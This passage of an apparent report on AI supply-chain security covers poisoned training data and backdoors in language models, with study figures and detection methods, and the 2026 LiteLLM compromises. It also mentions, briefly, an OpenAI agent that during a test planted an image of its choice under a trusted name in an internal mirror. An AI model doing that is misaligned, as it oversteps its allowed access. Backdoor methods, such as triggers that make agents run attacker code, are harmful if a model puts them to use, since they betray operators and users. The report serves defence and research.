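The retailer's chatbot depends on Hugging Face in several ways. Its base model comes from there, and the matching model and the public dialogue dataset quite possibly do too. Hugging Face also publishes libraries that load models. A company that avoids the site may still get models from it through Google's or Microsoft's catalogue.

Most of the signs an engineer would check also come from the hub, including the owner's name, the download count, the scanner results and the hash on the file's page. An intruder with enough control of the hub could change all of them along with the file. Even a pinned revision offers limited protection, because in an ordinary download the hub both looks up the revision and sends the files. The engineer's own computer would have to check that the files match the revision.

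A hash stored somewhere else can still be used to check a model after the breach. If the retailer had kept the March hash of its base model on its own servers, an engineer could have checked a fresh download against it on 16 July. A company that first downloaded the model on 12 July has no earlier hash to compare with, so it would need one from the maker's own website or from someone who had the file before the breach.

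The maker's digital signature would help that company too. A thief who steals a laboratory's Hugging Face token can upload a file to its account but cannot sign the file without the laboratory's private key. This works only if the laboratory signs its models and the retailer got the public key from somewhere other than the hub.

Saraf and Balassiano also recommend a local mirror, which is a private copy of the model that the company scans before use. Changes on Hugging Face in July would not have affected a chatbot that loaded its model from such a copy. But a mirror that automatically fetches the newest version by name will also copy a bad file, and attackers can target the mirror itself. OpenAI had an internal mirror for software packages and container images. During the same test, one of OpenAI's agents got the mirror to store an image the agent had chosen under a trusted image's name.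 OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the substitute. A system that checked the image's hash before starting it would have rejected it.

### What a bill of materials would have changed

A record that holds only names mostly speeds up the response. Once the news about Open-OSS/privacy-filter was out, a company could have searched its lists for that name and found every system that used the model. A careful reviewer might even have noticed earlier that the name said "Open-OSS" instead of "openai". But nobody can tell from a list of names that a stranger has taken over an old account, because the name stays the same. On 16 July, the retailer could have used such a list to find which parts came from Hugging Face, but not to check them.

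Adding a revision and a hash makes prevention possible if the build pipeline rejects anything that does not match them. The stranger's repository would not contain the recorded revision, so the build would fail instead of taking the wrong model. The pipeline would also reject a file that an intruder had altered on the hub, if the retailer had recorded the hash before the change. Without an automatic check, the hash would only help to reveal the change, perhaps after the chatbot had run the altered file for a week.

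The fuller record protects much less against look-alikes. An engineer who chose Open-OSS/privacy-filter by mistake would have recorded the fake's revision and hash, and every later check would have passed. A rule that allows only approved accounts would have blocked it based on the name alone.

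## Poisoned training data

Approved accounts, pinned revisions and signatures protect a model only after its maker has finished it, so they don't help if the maker unknowingly trained it on text that an attacker wrote.

The retailer's chatbot learned from data in two stages. First, a laboratory pretrained the base model, meaning it trained the model from scratch on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web. The retailer's engineers then fine-tuned it on old support chats and a public dialogue dataset. The laboratory controls hardly any of the websites it collected, and the engineers don't know who contributed to the dialogue dataset. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that pretraining text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can publish something that might end up in a model's training data. Data probably has more suppliers than any other part of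 the chatbot, and most of them don't know they are supplying it.

An attacker who poisons data often wants to plant a backdoor. A backdoored support chatbot might behave normally for months and then approve any refund request that contains a certain phrase, called the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malware in a model file. The model learns a backdoor in training and stores it in the same weights as the rest of what it learned. Safetensors and file scanners offer no protection, because the file contains only weights, and they are the weights the laboratory meant to publish.

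### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models hard to poison. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

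*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested this assumption. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

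The backdoor was a harmless one, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, while many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning. They had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged.

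The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes. Perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 or more in the other three.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, the poisoned share is

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents | Roughly one token in |
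|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 330,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620,000 |

The attack still worked on the largest model, even though the poison was diluted more than 20 times as much in its training data as in the smallest model's. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which would offset the dilution.

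Souly and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples with 1,000 clean examples as with 100,000. If the public dialogue dataset the retailer used contained poisoned examples, adding more of the retailer's own chats might not prevent the attack.

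The experiment did not test models above 13 billion parameters or whether a pretraining backdoor survives realistic safety training. The backdoors it planted in pretraining only made models produce gibberish or, in a smaller experiment, switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, and Anthropic thinks that getting documents in is an attacker's main difficulty, more than writing enough of them.

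### From a web page to a working agent

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often a stranger's comment on a web page would reach a training dataset. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced comments in archived pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining. They then ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

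Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The inserted text survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages that got that far passed the filters. Multiplied together:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the dataset, which is feasible with automated posting. But this estimate combines two studies that aren't fully comparable. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would carry far less poison than 250 documents of 1,680 tokens. Many sites also block automated comments in ways that an archived page doesn't show.

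Graf and colleagues then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, for example Citroën over Renault. When the poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of this effect, bringing the rates to 54.0% and 51.3%. It removed more of the effect in the larger models than in the smallest.

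In October, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported a more worrying result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to train the models into agents that carry out requests by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared.

The backdoor survived in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of requests when the trigger was a type of file path that would occur naturally on a targeted company's computers. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads, the figure was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the command almost never appeared. The poisoned models also did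 as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size), so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

However, 0.1% is a lot of poison. The team also tried 0.0005%, or about 2,500 short documents, in a single training run with the rare string as the trigger. The agent produced the command on 1.4% of requests, compared with 20.0% in a matching run at 0.1%. Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in 2025. A harmful action that has to survive later training therefore seems to need much more poison than gibberish does. Nobody has tested the file path, the more effective trigger, at the lower dose, and it might work better.

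The two 2026 studies also found opposite effects of model size. Larger models lost more of the company preference during later training, but they kept more of the agent backdoor. The backdoor's success rate with the file path was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that clean training corrects a general preference because ordinary conversations often involve preferences but never include the trigger.

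### Datasets that change after publication

Some datasets list web addresses instead of including the content, so each user has to download it. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images with their captions. Publishing a list saves storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems, but the owner of an address can replace the image after the list is published. If the owner stops paying for the domain name, a new owner can do the same.

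Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found lapsed domains in every dataset of web links they studied. Buying enough of them to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M would have cost at most $60 a year. The team bought a few domains for each of ten datasets and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server returned only error messages. In a separate simulation, altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The team searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

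The remedy is to publish a hash of each image along with its address. The downloading software then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, those of six datasets added hashes, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool.

Enforcing the hashes stops the attack, but it also throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Developers would lose the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still available, though most had probably just been resized or saved in a different format. This loss may be why three large datasets released after the study first appeared came without hashes.

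Hashes also can't detect content that was already bad when the maintainer collected it. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy permanently, and the snapshot's hash is still correct. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, before accounting for limits such as blocked accounts.

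### Filtering the data and testing the model

Developers already filter web text heavily, mostly for quality. In Graf and colleagues' study, the filters rejected 94.5% of the pages with inserted comments that reached them, but they also rejected 92.8% of the pages with their original comments. The filters were removing pages for poor quality, and the poison made little difference.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed gibberish attacks like the one in the 250-document experiment, but about two thirds of the false claims survived. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that simple filters caught a standard trigger-word backdoor in fine-tuning data, but none of 11 defences reliably stopped a subtler attack. The subtler attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather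 than the number of poisoned examples.

Provenance records could help developers filter by source. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of the same page from different dates to see what strangers have added. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources. Neither team measured how much poisoned data these measures would stop.

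The alternative is to test the finished model. Trying phrases at random is impractical because the trigger could be almost anything. Microsoft's researchers found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and repeat parts of them when prompted with the markers that normally come before a user's message. Microsoft's scanner collects 510 such outputs, looks for fragments that recur, and checks how the model reacts to each one. A real trigger tends to make the output less varied, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

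*Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produces the same output. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are good results, but with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

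The larger doubt is whether the scanner would find a backdoor planted during pretraining. The researchers planted the backdoors in 45 of the 47 models themselves, by fine-tuning on conversations. Poisoned text on a web page need not look like a conversation, so the markers might not get the model to output it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models of up to 24 billion parameters with language-switching backdoors from pretraining, and found that the triggers partly used the same components that normally determine the output language. That overlap might make the triggers harder to distinguish from normal behaviour. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so the retailer could use it on an open model but not on a commercial one accessed over the internet.

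Other tests help only partly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranked phrases similar to the real trigger highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the bad behaviour, were able to work out the trigger for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

It may be easier to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in models built for such experiments, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity have detected almost without error that a backdoor was about to activate. It also reports that specialised training can make backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger, though this is not guaranteed to work in general.

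Hu and colleagues think the most practical defence is to control what an agent can do. If a person has to approve every refund above £50, a retailer's backdoored chatbot can't give away much at once, whatever the trigger is.

### What a dataset record would have changed

A dataset's hash could have prevented the attack through lapsed domains if the downloading software had rejected files that didn't match. Comparing hashes could also reveal that an image already on the retailer's disks had changed since the maintainer listed it. But if 250 poisoned documents were in the dataset when somebody computed the hash, every later copy will contain them and pass the check.

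A record of data sources is more useful once someone knows that one of them is bad. Suppose the maintainers of the public dialogue dataset announce that a contributor slipped poisoned conversations into version 3. If the retailer's AIBOM lists the datasets and versions behind each model, an engineer can find the affected chatbots in minutes. The retailer can then remove the bad conversations and fine-tune the original base model again, which is manageable. Without the record, the engineers would have to remember which data they used, and Ma and colleagues found that few developers write this down.

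For the base model, the dataset's name would help much less. If the bad text came from comments on a few hundred websites, an entry that reads "Common Crawl" would flag almost every base model. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3 and all of them in two other popular open datasets. To find out whether the bad pages got through its filters, the laboratory would need a list of every page it trained on, with dates and hashes. The G7's list has fields for datasets, but a company that treats its training data as a trade secret is unlikely to share that much detail.

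Even a perfect list wouldn't repair the model, because deleting a document from the dataset leaves the weights unchanged. Graf and colleagues warn that the developer may have to retrain from scratch, which the retailer could not do for a base model. The retailer could switch to a different base model, or stop the chatbot from issuing refunds during an investigation. The list would at least make that investigation easier. If the laboratory still has the poisoned pages, its testers can search them for a likely trigger and try it on the model, instead of looking for a trigger without any clues.

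## The two compromises of LiteLLM in 2026

In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. LiteLLM does the same job as the model gateway in the retailer's chatbot. Even a basic SBOM would list the gateway, so these attacks should be a fairly easy test for one.

### One program that holds many keys

Each commercial AI company has its own request format and access keys. A gateway lets the chatbot send every request in a single format, then translates each request and adds the right key. LiteLLM, the company that makes the gateway of the same name, advertises access to more than 100 models this way.

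LiteLLM comes as a Python library and as a proxy, a server that a whole company can share. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격 (2026)*, an account on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, explains that the proxy keeps the keys for every provider in one database. Anyone who breaks into that server can therefore use every AI account the company has and run up bills on it. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* considers the March attack especially severe for the same reason.

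LiteLLM had over 95 million monthly downloads in March, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog. Some of its users never chose it, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it as a transitive dependency.

### March: a scanner in the build pipeline

The March attack started with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's build pipeline ran it on the company's own code. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used a hijacked service account to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. The group also moved 75 of the 76 version labels on a Trivy add-on for build pipelines, so a pipeline that asked for an older version by its label could get the malicious one. Only pipelines that pinned the add-on's exact contents were safe.

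According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, LiteLLM's pipeline left the Trivy scanner unpinned and downloaded its newest release on every run, without checking the hash. The malicious release then collected the credentials it could reach and sent them to the attackers.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains that every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment. The scanner could therefore read the credentials for publishing to PyPI and to the company's stores of Docker images, though a scanner doesn't need them. (A Docker image packages a program with everything it needs to run.) The credentials were also long-lived, so they still worked five days later.

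At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers used them to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon after. The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and did not change its source code. Both versions searched the victim's machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's. Version 1.82.8 did this whenever Python started, even to run a program that did not use LiteLLM.

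A bug in the malware led to its discovery. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that each copy of the malware started Python again, which started another copy, until one user's machine ran out of memory. The user, McMahon, traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings, which spread through developer forums within the hour. If the attacker had avoided this bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

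PyPI then quarantined the package, blocking downloads. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts the quarantine at about 11:25, which roughly fits. Giskard (2026), a company that used LiteLLM in some of its services, puts it later, at about 14:00. As a precaution, LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 to check whether they were affected.

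The Trivy link is LiteLLM's best explanation, but it is not certain. LiteLLM's first notice also raised the possibility that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, and BoostSecurity could not confirm exactly how the attackers got the credentials.

### Who escaped in March

The attack affected people whose installer fetched the newest LiteLLM from PyPI while it was under way, either directly or because another program needed it. Anyone who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier, or installed LiteLLM from its source code on GitHub, was safe. Giskard's commercial customers were unaffected because Giskard had pinned an older version.

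Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were also unaffected, because the image's build pins its dependencies to exact versions and did not use the malicious PyPI packages. Pinning could not have stopped the attackers from replacing the image with a malicious one, though, and they may well have had the credentials to do so, since Dholakia and Jaff list the Docker credentials among those the pipeline exposed.

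### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM stopped publishing for six days, replaced its credentials and hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response team, to investigate. Its staff compared the previous 20 releases with the source code and found no sign of tampering, and the security firm Veria Labs reviewed the result. LiteLLM also deleted about 6,000 old branches (side copies of the code) that an attacker might have used.

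The bigger changes were to the pipeline:

- LiteLLM began pinning its build tools, and planned to wait before adopting new versions of them.
- It separated testing, security scanning and publishing, so that a bad scanner could no longer read the publishing credentials.
- It moved towards temporary publishing credentials, which a thief could not save for later.
- It started signing its Docker images.

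Version 1.83.0, the first from the new pipeline, came out on 30 March. LiteLLM later started a bug bounty, and Veria Labs continued its audit.

These were sensible responses to what had happened. Dholakia and Jaff wrote that signing would keep users safe even if someone published a malicious release with stolen PyPI or Docker credentials, but the attacker in October didn't need to steal such credentials.

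### October: a key that nobody revoked

On 27 May, nine weeks after the first attack, someone at LiteLLM accidentally put a master key to an internal system that ran AI agents in a public code repository. According to the company's report of 23 October (LiteLLM, 2026), staff quickly noticed the mistake, removed the file and identified the exposed keys they needed to revoke, but never revoked this one.

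The key still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when an attacker used it to get into the agent system. The system held a GitHub token, a string that works like a password, because its agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. An agent needs very limited access to propose a change, but this token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. Two-factor authentication did not stop the attacker, because the owner had already passed that check when the token was created.

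That evening, the attacker ran temporary jobs in LiteLLM's repositories to steal two engineers' tokens, and deleted the records within minutes. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

Eleven days later, the attacker targeted the repository that controlled LiteLLM's releases. The attacker wanted the pipeline to build LiteLLM from a look-alike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". LiteLLM had restricted who could approve changes to the release repository, and the attacker's first attempt failed. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions.

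Normally, publishing a release also required approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to release a version together. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

The relaxed rule made the attack easier but probably did not determine whether it succeeded. LiteLLM concedes that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule. Removing it would have left more traces in the logs, though, which somebody might have noticed.

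The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives a detailed timeline for 21 October, to which LiteLLM's report adds when its staff found out:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes since release |
|---|---|---|
| 11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI | 0 |
| 11:46 | It publishes the Docker images | 6 |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, of the security company Upwind, reports the attack | 26 |
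| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of it | Almost 80 |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version | 103 |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images | 160 |

An outsider found the attack in 26 minutes, but the package was not quarantined for another 77 minutes. Much of that delay was probably due to the hour, since Machluf reported the attack when it was just after 5 a.m. in California. LiteLLM took even longer to deal with the Docker images because it had to wake the people who had access to the image store.

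Quarantine took about two and a half times as long after publication as it had in March, and this time Docker users were also exposed. Anyone who pulled the image tagged "latest" between 11:46 and 14:20 got the malicious version. Customers on LiteLLM's separate enterprise release were not affected.

### Why the new defences did not work

In March, the attackers stole credentials from the pipeline and published without it. In October, the attacker took control of the pipeline and published with it, which made most of the new defences irrelevant:

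| Safeguard | What it does against an attack like March's | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned build tools | Keep a new malicious scanner out | The attacker did not need a malicious tool |
| Separate build environments | Keep publishing credentials away from the scanner | The attacker changed the publishing process itself |
| Temporary publishing credentials | Leave nothing useful to steal | The pipeline could still publish as usual |
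| Signatures | Expose a Docker image that someone made elsewhere | The pipeline signed the malicious release |
| Restricted approvals | Have little effect, since the attackers bypassed the pipeline | They stopped the first attempt, until the attacker turned them off |

An important cause of both attacks was that a system held a powerful, long-lasting credential it did not need. Dholakia and Jaff had identified this problem in March, but LiteLLM evidently fixed it in the release pipeline and missed it in an experimental agent project. Revoking the key in May, or giving the agents a token that could only propose changes, would have prevented the October attack without any new technology.

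After the October attack, LiteLLM removed everyone from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure the attacker had not touched, and began revoking all tokens for its internal systems. On 23 October it replaced its signing key, and since 15 November it has signed releases without a stored key.

On 27 October, LiteLLM also announced a private registry, through which it will distribute its most urgent security patches before releasing them publicly. LiteLLM is concerned that attackers can use AI agents to work out a vulnerability from its published patch before most users have updated (LiteLLM, 2026). The registry would not have stopped either compromise, although it might reduce the harm from vulnerabilities in LiteLLM's own code.

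### What the October signature proved

LiteLLM wrote in its summary of the incident that its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release. If the retailer's engineers had checked the signature on the Docker image for 1.107.0, the check would presumably have passed, because LiteLLM's release system had signed the image and nobody had altered it since.

The engineers would probably have concluded too much from this. They might have wrongly assumed that LiteLLM's staff had approved the release, that the code came from LiteLLM's repository, or at least that the image was safe to run.

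Signing without a stored key solves only part of this problem. The pipeline signs with a temporary credential tied to its own identity, so an intruder has no permanent signing key to steal. According to the release notes of 4 December, reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), users should then check that the signature came from the main release process in LiteLLM's "project-releaser" repository. That seems to be the same repository the attacker altered in October, so the malicious release would probably have passed this newer check too.

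Checking where the code came from would have been more useful. If the pipeline had produced a trustworthy record of the code's origin, a program could have compared that record with the expected address and detected the extra hyphen in "Berri-AI", which a person might easily have missed.

Comparing the published package with LiteLLM's real source code would probably have exposed both attacks. LiteLLM did this by hand for 20 older releases after March, and a customer could do it for each new one. But few customers would want to do this for hundreds of libraries, and an attacker who controls the whole GitHub organisation could put the malicious code in the real repository. The October attacker had that access but chose a look-alike, perhaps because LiteLLM's engineers would have spotted a change to their own code sooner.

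### Downloads, victims and arrests

The cloud security company Wiz estimated that the malicious October release was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). As with the malicious models, the number of victims is probably much smaller.

For comparison, 95 million downloads a month is about 2,200 a minute:

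95,000,000 ÷ (30 × 24 × 60) ≈ 2,200

At that rate, people would download LiteLLM about 227,000 times in 103 minutes. If the March figure still held in October, the malicious version made up only about a fifth of downloads during the attack. Many of the others may have come from systems pinned to an older version. At the same rate, there would have been about 88,000 downloads across all versions during the 40-minute March attack, and presumably only some were of the malicious versions.

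Within about four and a half hours of the October release, someone was using Amazon cloud credentials stolen through it to check which AI models they gave access to. Wiz recognised this as typical of "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on someone else's account at the owner's expense. When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release. Companies rarely have much reason to announce a breach, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that few were harmed.

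Police have made arrests over the wider campaign that included the March attack. Martin (2026) reported in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* that on 26 August Australian police charged two men from Perth, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. The police allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP and received cryptocurrency for their work. Mullick (2026), in *FBI, Australian police arrest two cybercrime suspects*, put the group's alleged victims at more than 1,000 organisations worldwide. That figure covers all of TeamPCP's attacks, and it's unclear how many victims used LiteLLM.

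The charges are still allegations. The October attack came eight weeks after the arrests, and the attacker remains unidentified. The attacker might have been someone else from TeamPCP, or someone outside the group who found the key in a public repository.

### Would LiteLLM's own list have included Trivy?

Even a complete and accurate SBOM for LiteLLM would probably have given no reason for concern on 20 March, because it would not have listed Trivy. LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy and used its results, but did not include it in the published package.

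A list of the tools in the pipeline would have been far more useful, mainly to LiteLLM. Five days passed between the malicious Trivy release and the attack on LiteLLM's users. If LiteLLM had learned of the malicious release in that time, it could have searched the list, seen that its pipeline used Trivy, and replaced the stolen credentials before anyone used them. This faster response would have prevented the harm to the retailer and everyone else downstream.

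This depends on someone acting on the news. LiteLLM already knew in May that it had exposed a master key, and a bill of materials would not have led anyone to revoke it. The agent system was also not part of the LiteLLM package, and a bill of materials would not normally list a company's passwords. So even one that included every build tool would not have helped prevent the October attack.

An SBOM would also have failed to reveal either attack. The March packages never went through LiteLLM's pipeline, so any SBOM the pipeline produced would have described the earlier, harmless versions. In October, the pipeline could have generated an SBOM for the malicious release and signed the SBOM too.

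### How fast a customer could have answered

After each attack, every company that used LiteLLM had to find out whether it had installed a malicious version. An engineer at the retailer could search a complete and current list for "litellm 1.107.0" and have an answer within minutes. Without such a list, the engineer would have to ask each team and inspect each system, which could easily take days.

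Learning that a product is not affected by an attack can be just as useful as learning that it is. On 11 May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including one from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM could tell its customers that they were not at risk through its software, because it connects to Mistral's models without using that package. Giskard gave its commercial customers a similar assurance the day after the March attack.

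Speed also mattered more here than with the malicious model files. The malware stole credentials as soon as it ran, and no list could undo that, but stolen credentials are harmless once their owner replaces them. In October, an engineer who heard the news at the time of the quarantine had less than three hours before the attacker was known to be testing Amazon credentials. With a list, the retailer could probably have replaced its most important keys in time. The list would only have sped up the response, but that could have spared the retailer a very large bill.

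Keeping the list current is hard when an attack lasts 40 or 103 minutes. Suppose the retailer makes a new list every night, and its pipeline installs the malicious release at 12:30 p.m. An engineer who searches the list an hour later finds version 1.106.2, the last safe one, and wrongly concludes that the chatbot is fine. To prevent this, the pipeline would have to update the list with every build. It would also have to record the exact version or hash of a Docker image, because the "latest" tag pointed to one image at 11:45 and another at 11:47.

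A list for the chatbot would also leave out many of the machines at risk. According to Microsoft's analysis, the October malware ran whenever Python started, so it could steal credentials from a developer's laptop or from a build machine that lasted only a few minutes. After the March attack, LiteLLM published a volunteer's scripts for searching build pipeline logs for the two bad versions. Many companies apparently had no better way to find out whether they had installed them, and for temporary machines the logs may be the best record.

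A rule refusing every release less than a day old would have prevented the harm more reliably than any list, because the retailer's pipeline would have skipped all three malicious versions. Like pinning, the rule delays repairs, and LiteLLM created its private registry because it expects attackers to exploit a flaw soon after the repair comes out. The retailer could make an exception for urgent security releases, but someone would have to check that each one was genuine, and the malicious release in October would have passed a signature check.

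## Vulnerabilities in the software that runs models

Customers who had pinned LiteLLM 1.82.6 avoided the malicious releases of March 2026. A month later they needed to replace that version quickly because LiteLLM had disclosed two serious flaws in it, both ordinary programming mistakes.

SBOMs are best suited to vulnerabilities introduced by mistake. Unlike malware, which does its damage when it first runs, these vulnerabilities do no harm until an attacker exploits them, so a company that updates in time avoids the harm.

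### The weekend attack on LiteLLM

The more urgent flaw was an SQL injection, in which a program runs text from a user as part of a database command. LiteLLM's proxy looks up each caller's key in its database, and in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 an attacker without a key could tamper with that lookup. According to the flaw's CVE entry, MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the attacker could read the database, including provider keys, and perhaps change it. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

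LiteLLM learned of the flaw through its bug bounty and released a fix, version 1.83.7, before announcing the flaw on its GitHub page on Monday 20 April. Automatic alert tools mostly read GitHub's central advisory database instead, and the advisory did not reach it until Friday at 16:17 UTC. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) reports that the security company Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours and seven minutes later, at 04:24 on Sunday.

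The attacker went directly to the tables that hold LiteLLM's most valuable keys, probably after studying the public source code or having an AI model study it. Clark did not confirm that the attacker obtained any keys, and did not see anyone use a stolen key afterwards.

How much warning a company had before the first attempt to exploit the flaw depended on where it looked. LiteLLM's own page gave more than five days' warning, and GitHub's database gave a day and a half, mostly over a weekend. The CVE catalogue published its entry on 8 May, 12 days after the first attempt. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities the same day. The US vulnerability database, NVD, lists 11 May as the deadline for federal agencies to act.

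*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting with 12 people from six US government agencies, where a participant complained that CVEs can take several months to appear.

### How two lesser flaws became a critical one

LiteLLM's other flaw let anyone with a valid key, even one with few privileges, run commands on the gateway's machine. MITRE's second *LiteLLM* entry (2026) lists versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 as affected and the score as 8.7. An outsider apparently had to steal a key first.

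A flaw in Starlette, a Python library that handles incoming web requests, removed that obstacle. LiteLLM's proxy is built with FastAPI, a toolkit that uses Starlette. According to InfoQ's *BadHost Vulnerability Exposes AI Agents, Evaluators, and LLM Gateways* (2026), Starlette has 325 million downloads a week. Before version 1.0.1, an attacker could send a request to one address and make Starlette report another. If a program used the reported address to decide whether a request needed a key, the attacker could get in without one.

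The Starlette flaw alone scored 6.5, a medium rating. In *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710*, the security company Horizon3.ai reports that its researchers confirmed on 1 June that the two flaws together let an attacker without credentials run commands on a LiteLLM gateway. They rated the combination 10.0, the maximum. Updating either component would prevent the combined attack, but companies should update both.

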